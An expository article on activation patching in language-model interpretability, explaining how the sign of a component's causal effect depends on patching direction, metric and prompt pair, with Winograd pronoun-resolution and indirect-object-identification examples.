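# What positive and negative causal effects of language-model components mean, with applications to pronoun resolution

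## How patching measures a component's effect

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling some place in it. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in the calculation, so even the people who build a model do not know in advance what its parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In activation patching, one of its main tools, a researcher runs the model on one text, replaces the output of a single internal part with the output that part produced on a different text, and measures how much the prediction changes. The sign of the change indicates whether the part made the correct answer more or less likely.

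### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which updates each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers have used to test many of their methods, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total.

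An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every token, each of them a vector. It compares the query at token i with the key at every token j, and the better the match, the more of token j's value flows to token i. With d for the length of the query and key vectors:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Queries and keys thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what travels.

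Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total at its token, the residual stream, from which all later components read. (A component here means any part of the model on which a researcher can intervene, from one head to a layer's whole vector at one token.) Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that because the stream carries earlier results past every component, information always has a route around the one a researcher patches.

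At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the place it has to fill into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the difference between two logits equals the log odds between the two tokens:

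logit(Paul) − logit(George) = log [ P(Paul) / P(George) ]

For now, this logit difference is the measure of the prediction. A component's effect can look different under other measures.

### A pair of sentences that differ in one word

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, study how models resolve pronouns. Their main example is this pair:

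- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.
- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

"He" refers to Paul in the version with "successful" and to George in the version with "available". Grammar can't distinguish the two men, because both names are singular and male, so the reader has to use knowledge of phone calls. Paul, as the caller, may succeed or fail in his attempt, while George may or may not be free to answer. Neither adjective identifies the referent by itself, so a model has to combine it with "tried to call", which appears several words earlier. Pairs like this, in which changing one word or phrase changes the referent of an ambiguous pronoun, are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

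To turn the pair into a prediction task, Yamakoshi and colleagues replace the pronoun with a mask token and compare the probabilities the model gives to "Paul" and "George" in its place. The deciding word comes after the pronoun, so the task needs a model that uses text on both sides of the mask, such as BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT. GPT-2 works from left to right, so it would have to predict the name before processing "successful".

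A prompt pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled way and have different correct answers. Researchers usually call one input clean and the other corrupted. For a Winograd pair these labels are arbitrary, since both sentences are good English. Here the clean sentence is the one with "successful", for which Paul is the correct answer and George is the wrong one.

### One patch, step by step

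*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates patching with a hypothetical network that adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that a particular location in the network holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the contents of that location, which should encode 9. Then the researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the contents of the same location with the saved ones. If the suspicion is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives by itself.

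On the Winograd pair the procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the "successful" sentence and record the logit difference, Paul minus George.
2. Run it on the "available" sentence and store the activations, that is, the vectors its components produce.
3. Run it on the "successful" sentence again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the stored one. All later components now compute from the altered stream.
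4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 1.

Suppose the "successful" sentence gives a logit difference of 2.0 and the "available" sentence gives −1.0, so changing the word shifts the difference by 3.0. If patching one head lowers the 2.0 to 0.5, the head's effect is 1.5, meaning its original activation pushed the model towards Paul. If the patch instead raised the difference to 2.4, the effect would be −0.4, meaning the original activation pushed the model away from Paul. The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

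Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how far the metric falls. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how far the metric rises. Write a for the clean input, a′ for the corrupted one, M for the component and Y for the metric, which stays Paul minus George throughout:

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

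denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Here Y(a, M(a′)) is the result of running the model on the clean input with the component fixed at its corrupted activation. A component's two effects can differ because the rest of the model is in a different state each time.

A researcher also has to choose how large a piece to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with coarse pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and token, and then moving to finer ones. Yamakoshi and colleagues worked in that order. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed word, so swapping the vector there amounts to swapping the word. As a sanity check, they confirmed that patching at that word in the early layers switches ALBERT's prediction.

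They then replaced a head's query, key, value or output separately. If replacing a head's value at "successful" has the same effect as replacing its output at the two names, the head appears to carry information from the adjective to the names. Patching the output alone could not show where that information came from.

### What to put in the component's place

The replacement activation doesn't have to come from the other sentence. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts. Both measure the effect of stopping a component from responding to its input at all, which is broader than the effect patching measures.

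Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A component may matter because it detects that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can disturb the prediction in any of these cases. Patching from "The Louvre is in" keeps the language and sentence type the same, so it identifies the components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies components that track the language.

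Another weakness of zero ablation is that zero is usually not a natural value for an activation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not regard it as principled, except for units whose default value is zero. The paper on the interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) describes it as out-of-distribution by construction. It can put the network into a state that no text would produce, and a drop in performance may then reflect that unusual state more than the component's role. Mean ablation is milder, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that no input produces the average activation either. There is also no second run to patch back into, so there is no denoising effect to compare with the drop in performance.

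Patching is precise because it measures only the effects of differences between the two prompts, but this means it can miss components that do the same thing in both. A head that marked the blank as a place for a person's name would have almost the same activation in both Winograd sentences. Its patching score would therefore be near zero, even if the model did much worse without it.

The choice of prompt pair therefore determines which components a study can find. Much of the patching literature uses a task called indirect object identification, or IOI, with prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". If a researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", the task stays the same and the answer switches to "John". If the researcher changes it to "Alice" instead, no name occurs twice, and patching can also reveal the components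 that detect the repetition.

Some studies corrupt the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, which avoids the need for a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word. They patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, while it recalled facts. Random noise produced a clear peak of effects around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one under word swaps, which hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into unfamiliar states and recommend word swaps, though they do not claim that the results with noise are illusory.

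### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, treated the problem for exposures and diseases. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave it a general form. In Pearl's example, a drug given for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The total effect is the difference in outcome between taking the drug and not taking it. The direct effect is the difference the drug makes when the patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when a patient who doesn't get the drug takes as much aspirin as they would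 have with it.

Put the changed word in place of the drug, an attention head in place of the aspirin and the logit difference in place of the patient's health, and a patch measures an indirect effect. The total effect then splits exactly:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)]

The first bracket is the noising effect, and the second is the direct effect, which bypasses the component. In the invented example, 3.0 = 1.5 + 1.5. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Robins and Greenland made this split and called the two parts the "total indirect effect" and the "pure direct effect".

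The names have since shifted and are easy to confuse. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the effect of changing only the mediator while the input stays at its reference value. When the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is the denoising effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect and call Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect".

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how one patient would respond both with and without the drug under otherwise identical conditions. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. With a language model, a researcher can run the same sentence any number of times and set any activation to any value, and so can calculate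 the effects for a given pair.

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads from the stream. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen target, while everything else receives the original activation. It can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or dampens the result. Pearl had already defined these effects, which he called path-specific, by switching off selected routes between variables instead of holding the variables fixed.

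In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the framework to gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Changing the noun therefore multiplied the ratio by more than 90, which is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set selected neurons to their values under "man". In a related experiment on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

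Another line of work started from hypotheses about the algorithm a model uses. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether a BERT model judges entailment between two sentences by working out how two words relate (dancing is a kind of moving) and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not". Their interventions on the model's internal vectors indicated that it does so on large subsets of their examples. The 2021 paper with the adding network generalised this into a method called "interchange intervention", which makes the same swap in the network and in the hypothesised algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree. Yamakoshi and colleagues take the swap and its name from this work but, like Vig and colleagues, report how far it shifts the odds between two answers.

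## What a positive or negative effect says

Yamakoshi and colleagues measure a swap by how far it shifts the odds between the two referents. Write C for the correct referent of a sentence, W for the wrong one and y for the odds in favour of C:

y = P(C) / P(W)

signed effect = log y before the patch − log y after the patch

A positive effect means that the patch made the correct referent less likely relative to the wrong one, so the original activation favoured the correct referent and the component is supporting. A negative effect means that the patch made the correct referent relatively more likely, so the component is opposing. If each referent is a single token, log y is the logit difference and the formula gives the noising effect. For longer noun phrases, each phrase's score is the average log probability of its tokens. The final effect is the average of the formula's results for the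 two sentences of a pair, each with its own correct referent.

In an invented example for the "successful" sentence, the unpatched model gives Paul a probability of 0.6, George 0.2, and all other words the remaining 0.2. The odds of Paul over George are 3 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.10.

| Run | P(Paul) | P(George) | Log odds | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | |
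| Head A patched | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +1.10 |
| Head B patched | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.95 | −0.85 |

Head A is supporting, because replacing its original activation makes the model stop preferring Paul. Head B is opposing, because replacing its original activation makes the model prefer Paul more strongly. An effect can be positive or negative even if the model's answer stays the same. If patching a third head gave 0.5 and 0.25, the model would still choose Paul, but the effect would be +0.41.

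### Sign conventions

Many researchers subtract the other way round, so that a supporting component gets a negative number. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that GPT-2 small uses in the IOI task by replacing each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They reported the resulting change in logit difference. Patching head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) lowered the difference, so this head has a negative number although it supports the correct name. Head 10.7 opposes the correct name and has a positive number, because patching it raised the difference.

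Both conventions can appear in one paper. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, study how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct answer is C, and they measure the logit difference between C and B. In their main experiments they denoise and record how far this difference recovers, so supporting heads have positive scores. To find which earlier heads feed one important head, they switch to noising and report the change, so negative scores mark positive contributions, as they point out. In the caption of the plot showing these scores, they interpret the sign correctly but describe the replacement backwards, with clean activations replacing corrupted ones. With that replacement, negative scores would mark opposing heads.

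*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) also uses denoising, but with a probability as the metric. The clean prompts show a relation by example (hot → cold, big → small) and ask the model to continue it (clean → ?). In the corrupted prompts, the examples no longer make sense (house → cold, eagle → small). The researchers insert a head's average activation from the clean prompts into a run on a corrupted prompt and measure the change in the probability of "dirty". A positive change means that the head supports that answer.

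The meaning of the sign changes again when a lower score is better. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tells the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a word, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The metric is the probability of the forbidden word. Rana replaces activations with ones from the same question asked without the prohibition, then subtracts the old probability from the new one. This is noising with "after minus before", but a positive number marks a supporting component, because the patch made the forbidden word more likely.

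Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, use a score of this kind too. They compare sentence beginnings with and without a negation, such as "can" and "cannot", and compute

score = log P(target word | affirmative beginning) − log P(target word | negated beginning)

The paper counts a score below zero as correct handling of the negation and a score above zero as a failure. It then patches affirmative activations into the negated run and reports the new score minus the old one. Heads 5.11 and 4.4 have large positive values, so by these definitions the patch made the model handle the negation worse, and the original activations supported the negated reading. The paper also treats a negative change as a sign that a component supports the negated reading. That doesn't follow from the definitions, because a negative change means the model handled the negation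 better without the original activation.

Suppose the target is the word that truthfully completes the affirmative sentence, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A model that takes account of "not" should give that word a lower probability after the negation, but this score counts the decrease as a failure. Anyone who disagrees with this choice has to reverse the sign of every effect in the study.

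One rule covers all these cases. Find the run that contains the component's clean activation and the run that differs from it only in containing the replacement, and subtract the second from the first:

signed effect = metric with the clean activation − metric with the replacement

The clean activation is in the unpatched run when noising and in the patched run when denoising. If lower values of the metric are better, the sign of the effect needs to be reversed.

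| Procedure | Number reported | Sign of a supporting component | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | before − after | positive | Yamakoshi and colleagues; the noising effect of Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
| Noising | after − before | negative | Wang and colleagues; the path patching of Kim and colleagues |
| Denoising | after − before | positive | the main experiments of Kim and colleagues; Opiełka and colleagues; the denoising effect of Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
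| Noising, lower metric is better | after − before | positive | Rana; Al Mofael and colleagues |

If a plot includes a patch at the changed word before the first layer, the sign of that patch's effect is the sign of support. This patch swaps the word itself, so it must count as supporting as long as the model responds to the word in the right direction.

### Effects of zero

Some heads may favour Paul in any sentence about Paul and George, perhaps because "Paul" comes first. If such a head has the same activation in both Winograd sentences, its signed effect is exactly zero.

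A little algebra shows how much a swap can miss in this way. Let Y be the logit difference, Paul minus George, and split its two values into a constant part b and a part c that depends on the changed word:

Y("successful") = b + c

Y("available") = b − c

In the invented example from the previous section, the logit differences were 2.0 and −1.0, so b = 0.5 and c = 1.5. The total effect of changing the word is 2c = 3.0, because b cancels out. If b were 2.0, the logit differences would be 3.5 and 0.5. The model would choose Paul in both sentences and get one wrong, but the total effect would still be 3.0. Swaps divide the effect of the changed word among components, so they can't trace the constant preference b to any of them.

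Under zero ablation, the same head can support the correct answer in one sentence and oppose it in another. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to Paul's logit in both the "successful" and "available" sentences, and that no later component reacts to its removal. In the "successful" sentence, where Paul is correct, ablating the head lowers the logit difference (Paul minus George) from 2.0 to 1.5, so the head supports the correct answer. In the "available" sentence, where George is correct, ablation lowers the difference from −1.0 to −1.5, which favours George, so the head opposes the correct answer. Its effect on the correct answer averages to zero over the two sentences.

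The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are averaged. Averaging over sentences that all favour Paul in the same way preserves the preference, while averaging over sentences with many different names should remove most of it. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with IOI, where every sentence repeats a name. An average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

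Accuracy figures from Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that constant preferences matter a great deal in practice. Their strict test requires the model to prefer the correct referent in both sentences of a pair, which in the notation above means that c is larger than the absolute value of b. Their weak test only requires the changed word to shift the preference in the right direction, which means that c is above zero. The largest ALBERT model passed the weak test on 81.5% of 200 pairs and the strict test on 31.5%. So on half of the pairs, the word shifted the preference in the right direction but not far enough to overcome a constant preference for one referent. Some of these shifts may be accidental, since a model that doesn't use the context would pass the weak test half the time. Still, the constant preference keeps the model from solving these pairs, and swaps can't identify the components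 behind it.

An effect can also be zero because a component raises the logits of both answers equally. A head that promotes names in general might add 1.8 to the logits of both Paul and George. Removing this contribution could lower their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1. The model would be much less likely to produce either name, but the odds would still be 3 to 1 and the signed effect would be zero. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an advantage of the logit difference, because it separates which name the model favors from how likely it is to produce a name. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, for example, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of IOI sentences, but the correct name's average probability was only 49%.

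A zero effect also does not show that a component lacks the relevant information. Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose activations are similar whenever two prompts involve the same relation, whether the prompts are in English, another language or multiple-choice form. They compared the 20 best heads on this measure with the 20 heads that had the largest patching effects. In four models, the two lists shared between zero and four heads, so most of the heads that represented the relation most consistently were not among those with the largest effects on the answer.

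### Patches that damage the model

A patch may also disrupt the model's processing without carrying any information about the two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in denoising, this disruption can look like support for the correct answer. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any damage lowers that probability and improves the logit difference.

In an invented example, the "available" sentence is the corrupted one, and the model gives Paul a probability of 0.1 and George 0.7. A patch that ruins the prediction might reduce both to 0.05. The log odds for Paul would then rise from −1.95 to 0, an apparent effect of +1.95, although Paul's probability has halved. In the "successful" sentence, the same damage lowers Paul's probability from 0.6 and George's from 0.2 to 0.05 each, which also looks like support, with an effect of +1.10. Such damage moves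 the log odds towards zero from either side, so it looks like support when the model answers both prompts correctly, and like opposition on a prompt that the model gets wrong.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. A patch that carries information about Paul should raise Paul's score as well as lower George's. As another safeguard, Yamakoshi and colleagues also swapped activations between sentences whose context words mean nearly the same, such as "accessible" and "available", and found no significant effects. This makes it less likely that swapping itself disturbs the model, though synonyms probably also change the activations less than "successful" and "available" do.

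### Prompts that the model gets wrong

When a model answers correctly, supporting the correct answer and supporting the model's own prediction are the same thing. When it answers wrongly, they are opposites. Suppose that in the "available" sentence the model gives Paul 0.6 and George 0.2, although George is correct. Patching one head changes these to 0.7 and 0.1. Relative to the correct answer, the effect is

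log(0.2 / 0.6) − log(0.1 / 0.7) = −1.10 + 1.95 = +0.85

The head supports George, the correct referent. The effect is −0.85 relative to Paul, the model's own prediction. A researcher who wants to know how the model could have found the right answer needs the effect relative to George, while one who wants to explain the mistake may prefer the effect relative to Paul. Yamakoshi and colleagues always use the correct referent. Their main layer-by-layer results include only pairs on which the model passes the strict test, so the two effects are the same there because the model predicts the correct referent.

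Rana tested 125 prompts on which the model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and 125 on which it used the word anyway. In each case, Rana replaced the late residual stream with the one from a run without the prohibition. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 where the model had obeyed and lowered it by up to 0.15 where the model had disobeyed. If obeying counts as correct, the original stream supported the correct behavior in the first group and opposed it in the second, but in both groups it supported what the model actually did.

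The second result is less general than it looks. Replacing the whole stream after the last layer reproduces the prediction without the prohibition, so the sign of the effect there shows whether the prohibition had lowered or raised the word's probability. The prohibition had raised it in only 27% of all 624 failures. The average for the patched failures is negative partly because Rana sampled evenly across levels of baseline probability, which gives extra weight to prompts where the word was unlikely to begin with.

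If a model fails often enough, the pattern of effects can change across a whole experiment. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns across GPT-2 models of several sizes, but in one experiment the pattern in GPT-2 small's residual stream was reversed, which they attribute to that model's low accuracy on the task.

### What the sign is relative to

The sign of a component's effect therefore depends on the prompt pair, the answer the researcher labels correct, the metric and the replacement activation. Changing only the metric can reverse the sign. Suppose a patch raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of the wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.15. The odds of the correct answer against the wrong one fall from 4 to 2, so the component is supporting if the metric is the odds. It is opposing if the metric is the probability of the correct answer, because the patch raised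 that probability.

Two experiments by Kim and colleagues show how the choice of prompt pair affects the result. In the first, they change only the second B, so the corrupted prompt might read "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". Restoring the early residual stream at that token restores the clean prompt. If the model favours C more strongly on the clean prompt, the restoration counts as support for C. In the second, they change every letter, so the corrupted prompt might read "All E are F. All F are G. Therefore, all E are", but they still compare the scores of C and B. Restoring the stream at the same token introduces the letter B into a prompt that contained neither answer. The most negative scores in this experiment are at the positions of the two Bs.

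In both experiments, the vector at the second B correctly represents that the token there is B. In the first, that information shows that the two premises share a term, while in the second it mainly makes B a more likely answer. An opposing component can thus contain accurate information that happens to make the wrong answer more likely.

A component with a negative effect can still favour the correct answer, because the negative sign only means that the original activation favoured that answer less than the replacement did. For example, a head might add 0.5 to the logit difference, Paul minus George, in the "successful" sentence and 0.9 in the "available" sentence. Patching the second activation into the first run raises the difference by 0.4, so the head's effect is −0.4 and it counts as opposing, although it favours Paul in both sentences. With zero ablation, it would count as supporting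 in the "successful" sentence.

The sign also doesn't identify what operation a component performs. Head 11.10 in the syllogism study supports the correct answer, C, by suppressing B. Heads 9.9 and 12.1 oppose C by copying B from the first premise to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues compare these two with induction heads, which continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text. B followed "all A are" the first time, so B is the natural continuation. Repeating an earlier continuation is often a good way to predict text, but it fails here because the researchers chose a task in which the repeated continuation is wrong.

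A component that opposes the correct answer may also be useful on that same task. During training, a language model incurs a very large penalty when it gives the actual next word a tiny probability. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads that oppose the correct name in IOI help the model avoid this penalty by making its predictions less confident. Such a head would lower the logit difference on nearly every sentence the model gets right, but would reduce the penalty on the few it gets wrong.

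## How the choice of metric can hide or invert a sign

Restoring an opposing component's clean activation lowers the metric, and removing that activation raises it. If the metric can't go any lower in the first case or any higher in the second, the component's effect stays hidden. The table shows how negative an effect can get under each common metric. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another across the whole vocabulary.

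| Metric | Lowest possible denoising effect | Lowest possible noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | −P(corrupted run) | P(clean run) − 1 |
| Log probability of the correct answer | no limit | log P(clean run) |
| Logit difference or log odds | no limit | no limit |
| KL divergence from the clean output | no limit, but the sign has another meaning | 0 |

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 in the clean run. Removing an opposing component can then raise the probability by at most 0.02, and the log probability by about the same amount. The log odds have no upper limit, so they can rise much more. If the wrong answer has the remaining 0.02, a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the log odds by 0.70.

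Yamakoshi and colleagues compute an odds ratio by dividing the odds before the patch by the odds after it. The logarithm of this ratio is the signed effect defined in the previous section. Without the logarithm, opposing components have ratios between 0 and 1, while supporting components can have any ratio above 1. In the earlier example, the ratio is 3 for head A, which supports the correct answer, and 0.43 for head B, which opposes it.

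### The floor under probability

Zhang and Nanda encountered the limit on denoising effects when they tried to detect the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored the clean output of one head at a time and averaged the effects over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads.

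Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are known to reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Both pass the test for a negative effect when the metric is logit difference, but only 10.7 passes when it is probability. The corruption lowers the correct name's average probability from 0.48 to 0.03, so a patch can lower it by at most another 0.03. The mean effect is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015. Head 11.10 scores −0.022, which is above the threshold of −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean.

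That score is large relative to the starting point, since restoring the head removes almost three quarters of the remaining probability. To be detected, an opposing head would have to reduce the probability from 0.03 to 0.003, a tenth of its value, while a supporting head would only need to roughly double it, to about 0.063.

When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original correct name had a probability of only 0.0005 in the corrupted run, so denoising could lower it by at most 0.0005. They detected both opposing heads with logit difference but neither with probability. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the same kind of corruption on 1,000 prompt pairs and measured denoising effects of −0.8 and −1.6 on the logit difference for the two heads.

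Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. Noising would have left more room for the probability of the correct name to rise. That probability is 0.48 in the clean run, so removing an opposing head could raise it by as much as 0.52.

Dividing the change by the starting probability doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric of this kind from an earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It averages two ratios:

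score = ½ [ (P′(correct) − P(correct)) / P(correct) + (P(wrong) − P′(wrong)) / P′(wrong) ]

Here P is the probability in the corrupted run and P′ the probability after the patch. They found that the first ratio usually dominates, because its denominator is tiny, and that this produces an extremely sharp peak in the results. The formula also treats support and opposition unequally. Neither ratio can fall below −1, so no opposing component can score below −1, while a supporting one can score in the hundreds. A tenfold change from a probability of 0.03 shows the imbalance:

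| Change in P(correct) | Difference | Difference / starting value | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.3 | +0.27 | +9 | +2.30 |
| 0.03 to 0.003 | −0.027 | −0.9 | −2.30 |

Only the logarithm gives the two changes equal size. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component's score, measured in probability, can therefore change because of the rest of the model, even if its own contribution to the logit stays the same.

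Accuracy and rank are even cruder because they change only when an answer crosses a threshold. A component that opposes the correct answer without changing the ranking therefore scores zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such metrics suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis but not for finding components.

### Scores for a single answer

Log probability has no floor in denoising, but it levels off once the correct answer is the model's top guess. It also doesn't distinguish between different causes, since the log probability of "Paul" can fall either because a component lowered the logit of "Paul" or because it raised the logit of another word, not necessarily "George".

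The raw logit of the correct answer separates these causes, but it can miss a component that acts only on the wrong answers. For questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) deals with this problem by subtracting the change in the average logit of all four options from the change in the correct option's logit. Suppose a component raises the logit of each of the three wrong options by 1 and leaves the correct one unchanged. The average rises by 0.75, so the measured effect is −0.75, and the negative sign shows that the component works against the correct answer. The logit difference between the correct option and any wrong option would change by −1. But if the component raised only one wrong option, the logit difference would change only if the researcher had chosen that option for the comparison.

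Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a short-term and a long-term option. They chose raw logits as the metric and used a gradient-based approximation to patching to score each component separately for each option. Separate scores distinguish a component that promotes the long-term option from one that inhibits the short-term option, when either can move the logit difference towards the long-term option.

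A raw logit has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a component that did this would appear to promote both options. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest shifting the logits so that their mean is zero, which removes this error.

### A false negative sign from random noise

A metric can give the wrong sign if the corrupted run is abnormal, even when the metric is far enough from its minimum to show negative effects. Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI experiment with random Gaussian noise added to the vector of the second "John". The correct name kept a probability of 0.13, and both opposing heads were now detectable with probability as the metric. Head 0.10 was detectable too, also with a negative sign. KL divergence gave the same result, while logit difference gave head 0.10 a smaller negative effect, below the detection threshold.

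Earlier work on the IOI circuit indicates that head 0.10 helps. On clean sentences, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda found that this attention pattern largely disappears under noise. They suspect that noise affects the earliest layers most. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy vector directly.

This explains why the head fails in the noisy run, but not why restoring its clean output would do harm. Later heads may be part of the reason. Zhang and Nanda found that the heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean sentences. Under noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the correct name (0.26) and the repeated one (0.21). Another group of heads normally steers them away from the repeated name. Restoring that group's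 value vectors recovered the full logit difference after a name swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but only about half of it under noise (0.49). The effect of a clean signal therefore depends on the state of the components that receive it. That makes a reversed sign for head 0.10 plausible, though the experiment doesn't show how the reversal happens.

Changing the metric can also reverse a sign, even with the same noise. In another task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 45. Under noise, Zhang and Nanda detected head 6.1 as negative with logit difference and as positive with probability and KL divergence. Logit difference here is the sum of the logits of all valid years minus the sum for all earlier years, so an unlikely year counts as much as a likely one, whereas probability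 depends mainly on the likely years. A head that promoted a few likely years and suppressed many unlikely ones could produce this disagreement. When they replaced the year with one ending in 01 instead of adding noise, the results were much cleaner, and no head had opposite signs under different metrics.

### Where logit difference goes wrong

As the previous section showed, general damage to the model can improve the logit difference and so look like support. Heimersheim and Nanda list this false positive as a risk for logit difference and possibly for the raw logit, but not for probability or log probability. In the earlier example, Paul's probability halved while the log odds improved, so probability and log probability would both have fallen.

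Checking the two answers separately can expose the damage, but what to look for depends on the direction of the patch:

| Patch | Supporting component | General damage when the model answers both prompts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | correct answer rises, wrong answer falls | both fall, the wrong answer further |
| Noising | correct answer falls, wrong answer rises | both fall, the correct answer further |

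In noising, the correct answer's score falls in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking the wrong answer's score too. The pattern in the two scores is only a guide, since a component may affect one answer's score and leave the other almost unchanged.

Yamakoshi and colleagues prefer the odds ratio because it has no floor or ceiling, but they warn that it ignores the absolute size of the probabilities and may be noisy when both noun phrases are very unlikely. Suppose a patch changes Paul's probability from 0.0002 to 0.0001 and George's from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The signed effect is +1.39, larger than head A's +1.10, even though head A moved a fifth of the total probability from one name to the other. Small changes in the probabilities of two words that the model would almost never produce can therefore look like a strong effect of either sign. Reporting the combined probability of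 the two answers would reveal such cases.

The experiment with three unrelated names raises this concern too, since neither original name appears in the corrupted prompt. But Vaidvanathan and colleagues also patched in the other direction, starting from the clean sentence, where the correct name is likely. The effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10 were again negative (−1.25 and −0.83), so tiny probabilities probably don't explain their signs.

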